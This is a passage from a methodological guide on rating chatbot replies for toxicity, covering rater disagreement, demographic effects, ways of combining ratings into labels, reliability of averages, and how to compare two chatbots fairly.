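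Raters who call everything "not toxic" would pass this test perfectly, so testers also need to check answer patterns and timing. Aroyo and colleagues checked both for DICES, two sets of chatbot conversations that they published with every individual rating. People talked to a chatbot for up to five turns, trying to provoke it into an unsafe answer, and the raters judged its last reply.

In the smaller set, 123 raters in the US each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe", a much broader category than "toxic". The larger set has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the US. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, but every conversation received 60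 to 70 ratings, each covering 24 questions.

In the smaller set, the median time per conversation was 120 seconds. Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that time. A rater who finishes in 30 seconds has less than two seconds for each question, even without reading the conversation. They also looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 of the 123 raters, which left 104.

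Filtering changed the make-up of the panel. It removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters (people of Latin American descent). The men may have been more careless. Whatever the reason, testers who want a balanced panel need to check the balance again after filtering and recruit replacements.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses the ratings from both sets and lists unusually frequent disagreement with the other raters as another warning sign. This sign is risky to use because someone who recognises a threat that most people miss will also disagree often. Homan and colleagues say the team inspected each suspicious rater's answers by hand before removing anyone, which reduces the risk. Testers who remove people just for being outliers will get a higher kappa, but partly by discarding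 sincere minority opinions.

Attentive raters also make mistakes, and a long questionnaire gives them more chances to do so. If raters wrongly answer "yes" to 1% of questions, 16 questions will produce an "unsafe" verdict on about 15% of harmless conversations.

### Ambiguous text and missing context

In one DICES conversation, the user typed "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure.

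The reply alone looks like a cheerful goodbye, and raters who saw only that would probably have agreed that it was harmless. Context can create disagreement as well as remove it. Even with the user's message, it is not entirely clear whether the user is joking about racist murder or planning to visit a historical site.

To find out whether missing context causes disagreement, testers can show the context to a randomly chosen half of the raters. Without random assignment, any difference could come from the raters themselves, as it could in some earlier studies of context. Testers should compare both agreement and the share of toxic ratings between the two halves. If agreement is higher with context because everyone can see that "Yes, I agree" endorses a hateful remark, the context has solved the problem.

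Showing context does not guarantee high agreement. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected Reddit comments in six languages and showed raters the thread that led to each one. Three fluent speakers of the language judged whether each comment might be toxic. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. Nobody rated the comments without the threads, so agreement might have been even lower that way.

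Testers can let raters answer "unsure" when a reply stays ambiguous. But in the smaller DICES set, only about 6% of overall verdicts were "unsure", compared with 33% "unsafe" and just over 60% "safe". Most raters chose "safe" or "unsafe" even on conversations where many others chose the opposite.

### Unclear instructions

Raters who receive only the word "toxic" have to supply their own definition. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. Of the 79 people who gave usable answers, about 60% mentioned insults and a third mentioned hate speech or attacks on someone's identity. Fewer mentioned profanity (19%), threats (16%) or off-topic or unconstructive comments (about 10%).

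Two raters could disagree about "Oh shit, I'm so sorry" just because one of them counts profanity as toxic. The best way to check for this is an experiment like the one by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. Such an increase shows that raters can apply a common rule, but not that they have come to agree about what is hateful, because they may dislike the rule they are following.

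In their main study, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the US rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". For 53% of comments the median rating was "not at all toxic", but all five raters agreed on only 28% of those.

All five raters gave the same rating to 15% of comments in the whole dataset. Nearly all of these must have been comments that everyone found harmless, since 28% of 53% is also about 15%. When any rater found a comment toxic, the five hardly ever agreed on how toxic it was.

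These figures exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary text. Kumar and colleagues chose more comments from the range of Perspective scores where pilot raters had disagreed most, and showed every comment without its context. Raters also had five ratings to choose from, so a single "slightly toxic" was enough to break unanimity.

### Different answers that are both right

Agreement was even lower on the type of toxicity. Raters who found a comment at least slightly toxic could mark it as an insult, identity attack, profanity, threat or sexual harassment, or any combination of these. The median Fleiss' kappa for a group of five raters was 0.10, and the best group reached only 0.57. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they marked exactly the same types just 0.4% of the time.

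This test is very strict because two raters match only if they choose the same combination of types, and five types can form 31 combinations. If one rater marks "insult" and another marks "insult" and "profanity", they count as disagreeing completely, although both may be right.

Schouten and colleagues have a name for this kind of case. They sort disagreements into five classes:

| Class | What happened |
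|---|---|
| Error | At least one rater made a mistake |
| Orthogonal | The answers differ, but all of them are correct |
| Conditional | The difference follows automatically from an earlier one |
| Subjective | The raters read the text differently but accept each other's readings as valid |
| Disjunct | None of these explains it, usually because a rater rejects another's reading |

One Reddit user linked an earthquake in Turkey to the country's turn away from secularism. One rater recorded the comment as implying that Muslim Turks had come to harm, while the others recorded it as implying that President Erdoğan or the government had behaved badly. The comment implied both, so the disagreement was orthogonal. A conditional disagreement would arise if raters chose different targets and then had to answer further questions about them.

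Schouten and colleagues applied the scheme to 47 English comments. When raters had to say what kind of claim a comment implied, they gave the same answer for 38% of the comments. Errors explained the differing answers for another 11%, and orthogonal answers for 23%. The disagreement over the remaining 28% was at least partly subjective or disjunct. A simple comparison of answers would have suggested 62%.

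The raters classified their own disagreements after seeing each other's answers, so they may have accepted them too readily. They also looked only at comments that everyone had already agreed were toxic by implication, so the percentages do not show why people disagree about whether a reply is toxic at all. The method would still work for that question, and it takes little effort. A tester could take 50 replies with split votes, ask the raters to explain their answers and count how many of the disagreements remain.

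### Experts disagree too

Testers might hire experts to try to avoid these problems. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They rated eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, on five-point scales with a written description of each point. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their ratings.

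A single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of only 0.269, measured with an intraclass correlation. This means about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from error. The psychiatrists also disagreed somewhat more about replies to suicidal users, where their ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points, than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where they differed by 0.46 points.

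Reliability was lowest, at 0.087, for whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Expert C explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. Expert A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Without the interview, Expert C's ratings look like those of a careless rater who clicks the same button every time.

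A filter for repetitive answers could have removed Expert C, who applied the most demanding standard in the study. It is therefore useful to ask raters to explain their ratings, in addition to checking timing and answer patterns. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure how consistent each expert was.

Jafari and colleagues argue that more training could not resolve the dispute, because one expert would have to abandon a reasonable clinical philosophy. This is true if the goal is to collect the experts' own opinions. But a guideline could state that a reply must include "I am an AI" to score above 2, and Expert A could apply that rule while disagreeing with it. Agreement would probably rise a lot. The dispute would then be about who should write the guideline, which can't be settled by measuring agreement.

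Experts also differ from the public. In the smaller DICES set, one of Google's trust and safety experts labelled each conversation and a group of five experts checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" for 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. Random mistakes would be unlikely to be so one-sided, so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard.

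*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) argues that testers should not treat every difference between crowd workers and experts as a mistake by the crowd. Experts know the company's policies, some of which rest on information that crowd workers cannot see, while crowd workers know from experience what certain remarks mean and whom they hurt. The paper cites a study in which community members recognised gang-related objects in Twitter images that trained graduate students had missed.

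The DICES totals give only modest support to the idea that crowds catch harms that experts miss, since this happened in at most 4% of the conversations. But those totals compare the experts with the crowd's majority. If 40 of the 104 raters recognise a harm, the majority label is still "safe", and their concern doesn't show up in the comparison. The experts' labels are better for testing whether a chatbot follows company policy, but testers need the crowd's individual ratings to find out whom its replies would upset.

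### Comparing groups of raters

If carelessness, missing context and unclear instructions don't explain a disagreement, raters may really judge the reply differently. Some of these differences may come from their backgrounds. *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the smaller DICES set. It measured agreement within each demographic group using Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between that group and everyone else using a closely related statistic. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio that is above 1 when members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders.

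| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
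| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested which ratios could be due to chance by randomly shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each rater's ratings the same, and recalculating the ratios. Repeating this many times showed how often nine randomly chosen raters would agree as closely as the nine White men did. This method suits the data because the same people rated every conversation, so the ratings are not independent.

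Neither gender nor age alone made a significant difference. Race made some difference, and combinations of race and gender made more. White raters agreed with each other less than with raters of other races, but this average combines White men and White women, who differed greatly. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for all raters.

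Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups on several statistics, so a few results would look significant by chance. The only ratio that remained significant after they corrected for this was the one for White men, and it comes from nine people, too few to represent White American men in general.

Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to the two DICES sets together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. The model gives each rater a baseline strictness and each conversation a baseline level of risk, then estimates how much a rater's race, gender, age and education shift the rating, alone and in combination. For each effect, it gives the probability that the effect exists and the probability that it is large enough to matter.

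Again, race and gender mattered more in combination than separately. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters were more likely to do so than older ones, according to the paper's tables and discussion, though one passage in its results states the reverse. The effect of race also depended on the conversation. Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe when experts considered it benign and a 53% chance when experts considered it extreme. For White raters, the chance rose by only 11 percentage points. There were just ten Indigenous raters, so the size of the difference between the two groups is very uncertain.

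The much larger study by Kumar and colleagues is better suited to estimating average effects on toxicity ratings. It compared the odds that different people would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding their other characteristics constant.

| Characteristic of the rater | Compared with | Odds of a "toxic" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 times |
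| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 times |

LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic compared with otherwise similar raters who weren't LGBTQ+. If a rater who isn't LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, a similar LGBTQ+ rater has a chance of about 41%. Men and women did not differ significantly. People who had been targets of abuse were stricter, while people who had only witnessed it were more lenient. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses may become desensitised. But the survey asked about these experiences after people had rated the comments, and someone who had just called many comments toxic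 may have been more likely to remember being a target.

### How much demographics explain

Demographics explain little about how any one person will rate a reply, which is a serious objection to choosing raters by race or gender. Studies of DICES support this objection. On average, a man and a woman agreed with an alpha of 0.175, two men with 0.187, and two women with 0.160, so sharing a gender made almost no difference to how well two raters agreed.

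The model by Homan and colleagues gives a similar result. Before they added demographics, the estimated spread in strictness between raters was 2.33, nearly as large as the spread in risk between conversations, 2.44. Ratings therefore depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. Adding all the demographic characteristics and their combinations reduced the spread between raters only to 2.25.

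That comparison is rough, because 44 raters did not report their race and the fuller model probably leaves them out. Another figure in the paper seems to suggest a larger role for demographics: about 30% of the variation is attributed to a set of factors that includes them. But that set also includes the phase of data collection, and the last phase used new conversations, so the share due to demographics alone is unknown.

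Kumar and colleagues also found that individuals mattered more than groups. They tried to predict which comments people would not want to see by choosing a threshold for Perspective's scores. A single threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate thresholds for age groups raised this to 44%, and separate thresholds for racial groups did not help. With a threshold for each person, accuracy averaged 68%.

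The last figure is probably too high. Kumar and colleagues seem to have chosen each person's threshold using the same few ratings they then tested it on. People who objected to nothing got the maximum threshold, which is bound to match their ratings. The advantage of individual thresholds would shrink on new comments, although it might not disappear.

The best reply to the objection is that toxicity tests rarely need to predict an individual's rating. They need a panel's label, and combining ratings partly cancels out personal quirks but not differences between groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the most common verdict among men with that among women for each conversation. These verdicts agreed with an alpha of 0.80, even though individual men and women hardly agreed. But the alpha between White raters' verdicts and everyone else's was only 0.55. Small group size can't fully explain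 this, because the Black, Asian and Latine groups were slightly smaller and their verdicts agreed with everyone else's at 0.74 to 0.80.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups over particular replies. In the conversation about the lynching tree, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters said "unsafe". If these shares held in the wider population, the chance that a majority of five randomly chosen raters would say "unsafe" would be 84% for Black raters and 25% for White raters. Older raters also called this conversation unsafe more often than the youngest raters (67% against 55%), the opposite of the general pattern for age.

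Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and a few gaps this large would appear by chance among 350 conversations. The history of lynching in the US is an independent reason to expect a gap here, but the example can't show how common such gaps are. To find out, testers would have to use a reply's subject to predict which raters will object to it, then check the prediction on new raters.

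Testers can recruit raters for relevant experience as well as for demographic balance. Aroyo and colleagues say they use demographics only as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure, but testers can ask about some of those experiences directly, at least roughly. A company testing a chatbot for a support group could ask potential raters whether they have been targets of abuse, preferably before they see any replies.

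Testers also need many more raters per reply than usual. Homan and colleagues recommend that, if money is short, each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one. With five raters per reply, a panel might include one Black rater or none, and testers could compare groups only by pooling many replies. Pooling would show if one group is stricter overall, but could easily miss a single reply that one group finds threatening and the others find harmless.

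## Combining several ratings into one label

Most testers combine the ratings for each reply into one label. The rule they choose can discard the minority views that they recruited more raters to capture.

### Common rules

Majority vote discards the size of the majority, so three toxic votes out of five and five out of five both produce the label "toxic". Korn and Welty (2026) illustrate this in *Building better AI benchmarks* with two texts that have the same winning label, although the votes on one lean much more clearly towards "toxic".

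An even number of raters can split equally, and so can an odd number if some of them answer "unsure". Testers can count a tie as toxic, count it as harmless, toss a coin, drop the reply or ask one more rater.

An "any rater objects" rule labels a reply toxic if at least one person does. It is useful for finding harms that few people recognise, such as a coded threat against a small group. But the measured toxicity rate rises as testers add raters, even if the replies are harmless. If each rater independently flags 2% of harmless replies by mistake, a panel of five flags about 10% of them and a panel of 20 flags about 33%. Testers can instead require a unanimous vote, but then one lenient or careless rater can clear any reply.

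An expert's verdict, often called a gold label, can replace the vote or settle only the ties.

| Rule | Three toxic votes out of five | One toxic vote out of five | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Toxic | Not toxic | The size of the minority |
| Any rater objects | Toxic | Toxic | The number of objections |
| Unanimous vote | Not toxic | Not toxic | Every objection that someone does not share |
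| Expert gold label | The expert decides | The expert decides | The whole vote |

Experts with a fixed rule can be very consistent. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, trained two linguistics students to call a tweet toxic only if it was explicitly aimed at other people and at least mildly aggressive. They agreed on 92.5% of 400 tweets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Two students given no criteria agreed on 76.5%, with a kappa of 0.52. The pairs also had different backgrounds, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

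Hou designed the criteria to protect casual swearing and African American English from false labels. But the criteria treat most ironic remarks as not aimed at anyone, so a sarcastic "Great argument!" would probably pass even if many readers felt insulted. The trained students' labels matched the original crowd labels on about three quarters of the tweets, but kappa was slightly below zero, meaning they agreed no more than expected by chance.

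### Why testers use majority vote

The main argument for majority vote is that mistakes cancel out. Suppose a reply has a correct label and each rater chooses it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right 90% of the time with three raters, 94% with five and 98% with nine. Wallace, Cai and colleagues describe majority voting as the optimal method when raters are unbiased experts in the subject. As with model judges, extra raters don't help if most of them share a mistake, such as not knowing an obscure slur.

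Majority vote also gives every rater the same weight, but latent class analysis does not. It assumes that each reply belongs to one of two hidden classes, and it uses the pattern of votes to estimate how often each rater says "toxic" about replies in each class. Suppose that 10% of replies are toxic, and that one rater flags 90% of the toxic replies and 5% of the harmless ones. A toxic vote from this rater multiplies the odds that a reply is toxic by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which raises them from one to nine to two to one. If two other raters click at random, their votes don't change these odds, so the reply has a 67% chance of being toxic even if both of them voted "harmless".

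Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tried this method on safety labels from simulated users. Five of the 50 users rated each of 200 messages. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed nearly every label, the method still recovered the right labels with high accuracy, because a rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. It did badly when most users answered at random. Ilagan assumed that the smaller class was the unsafe one, because the votes alone aren't enough to determine this.

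Like majority vote, latent class analysis assumes that every reply has one right label. If a few raters consistently recognise threats that the others miss, the method may score them as poor raters and give their votes less weight.

A second argument for majority vote is that somebody has to act on the ratings. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, point out that a comment platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, however divided people are. A chatbot filter similarly has to send or block each reply. The majority label is the single answer that the most people accept.

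This is a good argument for having a threshold, but the threshold need not be one half. If upsetting someone is worse than withholding a reply from someone who would not have minded it, the filter should block replies that upset only a minority:

block if toxic share > cost of withholding ÷ (cost of withholding + cost of upsetting)

If upsetting a reader is three times as bad as blocking a reply that wouldn't have upset them, the threshold for blocking is 1 ÷ 4, or 25% of raters calling the reply toxic. A developer who has stored only majority labels can't apply this threshold. Testers who want to know how toxic a chatbot is don't have to decide what to do with each reply, so they have less reason to discard the votes.

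### How the rule can decide the ranking

Majority voting removes minority opinions along with mistakes, because the vote count is the same whether 40% of raters made a mistake or were sincerely offended. In a new invented example, every reply from system A offends 40% of people. A fifth of system B's replies offend 90% of people, and the rest offend 5%. The mean toxic share is 40% for system A and 22% for system B (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%).

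Suppose three randomly chosen people rate each reply. The probability that a reply from system A gets at least two toxic votes is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. For system B, the probability is 97% for the very offensive replies and 0.7% for the others, which gives an overall toxicity rate of about 20%.

| Rule | System A | System B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxic share | 40% | 22% | A |
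| Majority of 3 raters | 35% | 20% | A |
| Majority of 19 raters | 19% | 20% | B, barely |
| Majority of 101 raters | 2% | 20% | B |
| Majority of a very large panel | 0% | 20% | B |
| Any of 3 raters objects | 78% | 31% | A |
| All 3 raters object | 6% | 15% | B |

Adding raters makes the majority labels more stable. Two separate panels of three raters would give the same label to 54% of system A's replies, compared with 70% for panels of 19 and 96% for panels of 101. But stable labels do not show which system is worse. A very large panel would correctly find that none of system A's replies offends most people, even though system A offends people nearly twice as often as system B.

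A developer who expects many kinds of users and wants to upset as few of them as possible should prefer system B. A developer who mainly wants to avoid replies that nearly everyone would condemn should prefer system A. Testers should choose between these aims before they choose a rule, and certainly before they see the results.

The tie rule can matter just as much. With four raters per reply, counting ties as toxic gives system A a toxicity rate of 52% and system B a rate of 21%. Counting ties as harmless gives 18% and 19%, which reverses the ranking. Breaking ties at random gives the same expected rates as using three raters.

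Neither the toxic share nor the majority label shows who is offended. The same 40% of people might find all of System A's replies toxic while everyone else finds none of them toxic. Or a different 40% might find each reply toxic, so that everyone finds two replies in five toxic. To tell these situations apart, testers need the same people to rate many replies, and need to record who gave each rating.

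### How averaging improves reliability

Testers who average ratings instead of voting can predict how much extra raters will help. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of K ratings, where r is the reliability of a single rating, measured with an intraclass correlation:

reliability of the average = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single rating has a reliability of 0.1, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.25, and the average of seven has a reliability of 0.44. Reaching 0.8 takes 36 raters. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies had a single-rater reliability of 0.269, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.52.

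Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a simpler task, rating how similar two words are. They collected two sets of 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Using just two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the whole curve of reliability against the number of ratings averaged.

They argue that researchers who use averages should report the reliability of the averages as well as that of single ratings. For example, if single ratings have a reliability of 0.1, any two raters hardly agree, but averages from 36 raters have a reliability of 0.8, which means that another 36 similar people would produce much the same averages.

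The formula applies only to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. Testers who use majority labels can measure the labels' reliability directly by having two separate panels rate the same replies, taking each panel's majority label for each reply, and calculating kappa between the two sets of labels.

Paying for more items is sometimes better than paying for more raters. Korn and Welty used real toxicity and safety ratings to simulate tests with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the goal was to check a model against majority labels. Capturing the range of opinion required more raters, often more than ten per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if testers divided them well between items and raters.

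### Dropping disputed replies

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing items on which raters disagree. This makes the labels look cleaner, but the remaining items are no longer a fair sample. The table shows what would happen to systems A and B if five raters judged each reply and the majority decided its label.

| Replies that testers keep | Share of A's replies kept | A's toxicity rate | Share of B's replies kept | B's toxicity rate |
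|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 32% | 100% | 20% |
| At least four raters agree | 42% | 21% | 97% | 19% |
| All five raters agree | 9% | 12% | 74% | 16% |

The filter removes most of system A's replies because raters disagree about them. With the strictest version, system A looks better than system B, even though the chatbots and the raters' votes are the same.

Requiring raters to be unanimous can leave few toxic examples in real data. Gordon and colleagues cite a collection of about 24,000 tweets in which 5% were labeled hate speech by a majority of their raters, but only 1.3% by all of them. A test set limited to comments on which Kumar and colleagues' raters were unanimous would contain almost nothing toxic.

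Gordon and colleagues object that filtering out disputed replies removes the hardest cases, which will still come up once the system is in use, and hides opinions that users still hold. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) similarly calls it a gross oversimplification to fix datasets by minimising disagreement. Removing ratings from someone who clicked without reading is different, because the reply stays in the test. Testers who want a separate set of clear cases can report results for clear and disputed replies side by side, with the number of each.

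### Why classifiers look better against majority labels

Majority labels can also make a toxicity classifier look more accurate than its users would find it. A classifier that always gives the most common answer would label every reply from system A "not toxic" and match the majority label of a very large panel every time. But 40% of people would call each of those replies toxic, so the classifier would match individual raters only 60% of the time.

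Gordon and colleagues measured this gap with 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw released, each with four to ten ratings. They trained a popular type of classifier and calculated its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The classifier scored 0.973 against the combined labels and 0.726 against individual raters' opinions.

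They did not want to blame the classifier for raters' slips, so they used about 100,000 ratings from people who had judged the same comment more than once. If someone with a settled opinion gives the opposite answer with probability f, two of their ratings will differ with probability 2 × f × (1 − f). On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that f is about 0.18. Random slips pull a vote towards an even split, and the correction reverses this:

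corrected toxic share = (toxic share − f) ÷ (1 − 2 × f)

A comment with six toxic votes out of ten therefore has a corrected toxic share of about 65%.

A hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label perfectly scored only 0.734 against individual opinions. It caught only 49% of the cases in which a person had a settled view that a comment was toxic, because the majority disagreed with that person in the rest. The real classifier scored 0.726, so predicting the majority perfectly would have raised its score by only 0.008.

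Gordon and colleagues treat the perfect predictor's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. This is right for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, where a classifier that ranked comments by the share of raters who called them toxic would beat one that gave only yes-or-no answers. The size of the gap also depends on the estimate of slips. A different estimate raised the perfect predictor's score to 0.806, and leaving slips uncorrected lowered it to 0.697.

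The gap is large by any of these estimates, but it nearly disappears when questions have clear answers. When raters decided which meaning of a word a sentence used, a perfect predictor of the majority label matched 99.7% of individual opinions. On toxicity, however, a model judge that agrees with 95% of majority labels may still give verdicts that many users would reject, and testers need the individual ratings to find out how many.

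### Keeping the votes

The simplest alternative to majority labels is to report the mean toxic share. If the raters are a random sample, the mean's expected value is the same with one rater per reply as with 19, so testers can compare studies whose panels differ in size. But like an average of classifier scores, it can't distinguish many replies that each offend a few people from a few replies that offend nearly everybody.

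Testers can also report the percentage of replies that offend at least 10%, 50% and 90% of people. The figures would be 100%, 0% and 0% for system A, and 20% at all three thresholds for system B. Readers could then see that the systems fail in different ways.

A soft label keeps the distribution of votes for each reply, such as 55% "toxic", 35% "not toxic" and 10% "unsure". Developers can train classifiers to predict this distribution. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, found that models trained on majority labels tended to be very confident about texts that divided people. They trained models to express confidence that matched the human split. On a set of possibly offensive posts, the average gap between one model's predicted share and the raters' share fell from 20 to 16 percentage points, and accuracy on the majority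 label rose from 82% to 84%.

Part of the remaining gap may come from imprecise soft labels. They preserve the information in the votes, but each post had only five raters. If half of all people would call a post toxic, the share of five random raters who do so will differ from 50% by about 19 points on average.

Testers can also calculate a separate rate for each group of raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data, argues that majority vote silences minority perspectives and typically defaults to a Western, White and male one. The winning view must depend on who is on the panel, but a small group can lose every vote that concerns it. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a group that a reply demeans. All of them call it toxic, and so do 20% of the other raters. The toxic share is 28%, so the majority label is "not toxic", and a larger panel with the same make-up will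 only make that label more certain. The group's separate rate would be 100%.

Calculating a separate rate for each group requires enough raters in every group. Suppose testers have ten groups of five raters and flag a reply if at least two raters in any group call it toxic. If a reply offends only 10% of people in each group, the testers will still flag it 57% of the time.

### Predicting ratings that nobody gave

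Few projects can afford to have every rater judge every item, so some researchers use software to predict the missing ratings. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier in which one shared part processes the text and a separate output predicts each rater's answer. They trained it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that had been judged for hate speech. Only about three of the 18 raters had judged each post, but the classifier could predict all 18 raters' answers.

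The majority of the model's predicted votes matched the human majority label better than a classifier trained directly on majority labels did. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed hate speech and false alarms, were 59.5 and 57.3 out of 100. Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent, because the same phrase can count as hateful in one post and not in another if different people rate them. The improvement is small, though, and results on six emotions were mixed.

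Predicting disagreement may be more useful, because testers could use the predictions to decide which replies to send to more human raters. On the Gab posts, the spread of the predicted votes matched real disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose whose predicted ratings determine the label. Its model learned from individual ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The software draws many such juries from the raters in the dataset, predicts each juror's rating and returns the verdict of the median jury. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

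Gordon, Patel and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would supply by default, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications. With an ordinary majority vote, the mix of raters depends on who signed up, and nobody chooses it openly.

The jurors never see the comment, however, and the predictions of their ratings are rough. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions missed individual ratings by 0.62 points on average. This is much better than the 1.05 points for a model that predicted the same rating for everyone, but a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". A company could also pick a lenient jury to get a low toxicity rate, so testers should publish the make-up of the jury before they score any replies.

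*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with one another rather than by demographic category. This is sensible when demographics explain little about individual ratings, but testers would have to check that the raters in a cluster share a point of view and not just a habit of choosing the same option.

Language models can also predict a group's opinion without any ratings from its members. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. For 120 online comments, they compared the models' answers with the actual share among at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model's single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

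That is a lower standard than it may seem. If 40% of a group would find a comment toxic, the share among four randomly chosen members typically differs from that figure by about 24 percentage points. Adding raters reduces this error, but asking the same model again hardly helps because it tends to repeat its mistake. A model could therefore replace a very small panel but not a large one.

Amin and colleagues tested a model on the DICES conversations and found that its estimates were worse for narrowly defined groups and generally worse for less common ones. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes increased the error, apparently because the model began to apply a rule to the comment instead of estimating how people would react. Volunteers who guessed other people's opinions were better than most of the models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently.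 Testers who want to know whether a reply hurts a small group therefore still need to ask its members.

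## Testing whether one chatbot is more toxic than another

In the first invented test, 20 of system A's 200 replies and 14 of system B's 200 received the label "toxic", so their toxicity rates were 10% and 7%. A company that wants the less toxic chatbot needs to know whether system B would probably also do better with other prompts and raters.

### How to run the comparison

Both chatbots should answer the same prompts, because some prompts draw toxic replies from almost any chatbot. Testers then remove the chatbots' names, shuffle the replies and have the same people rate all of them. If strict raters judged chatbot A and lenient raters judged chatbot B, chatbot A would look worse even if the two were equally toxic.

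Hiding the names may not be enough, because raters can sometimes recognise a chatbot by its style. *CausalDetox* instructs raters not to guess which system wrote an output. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for comparing translation systems in two Namibian languages, will include five to ten translations in each session that the organisers already know to be good or bad, so they can exclude raters who misjudge them. Toxicity testers could do the same with blatant slurs and harmless greetings. They should not use borderline replies, because they would then exclude people for holding a minority opinion.

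The next step is to compare the two replies to each prompt. Suppose the labels in the invented test were as follows:

| | System B toxic | System B not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| System A toxic | 8 prompts | 12 prompts |
| System A not toxic | 6 prompts | 174 prompts |

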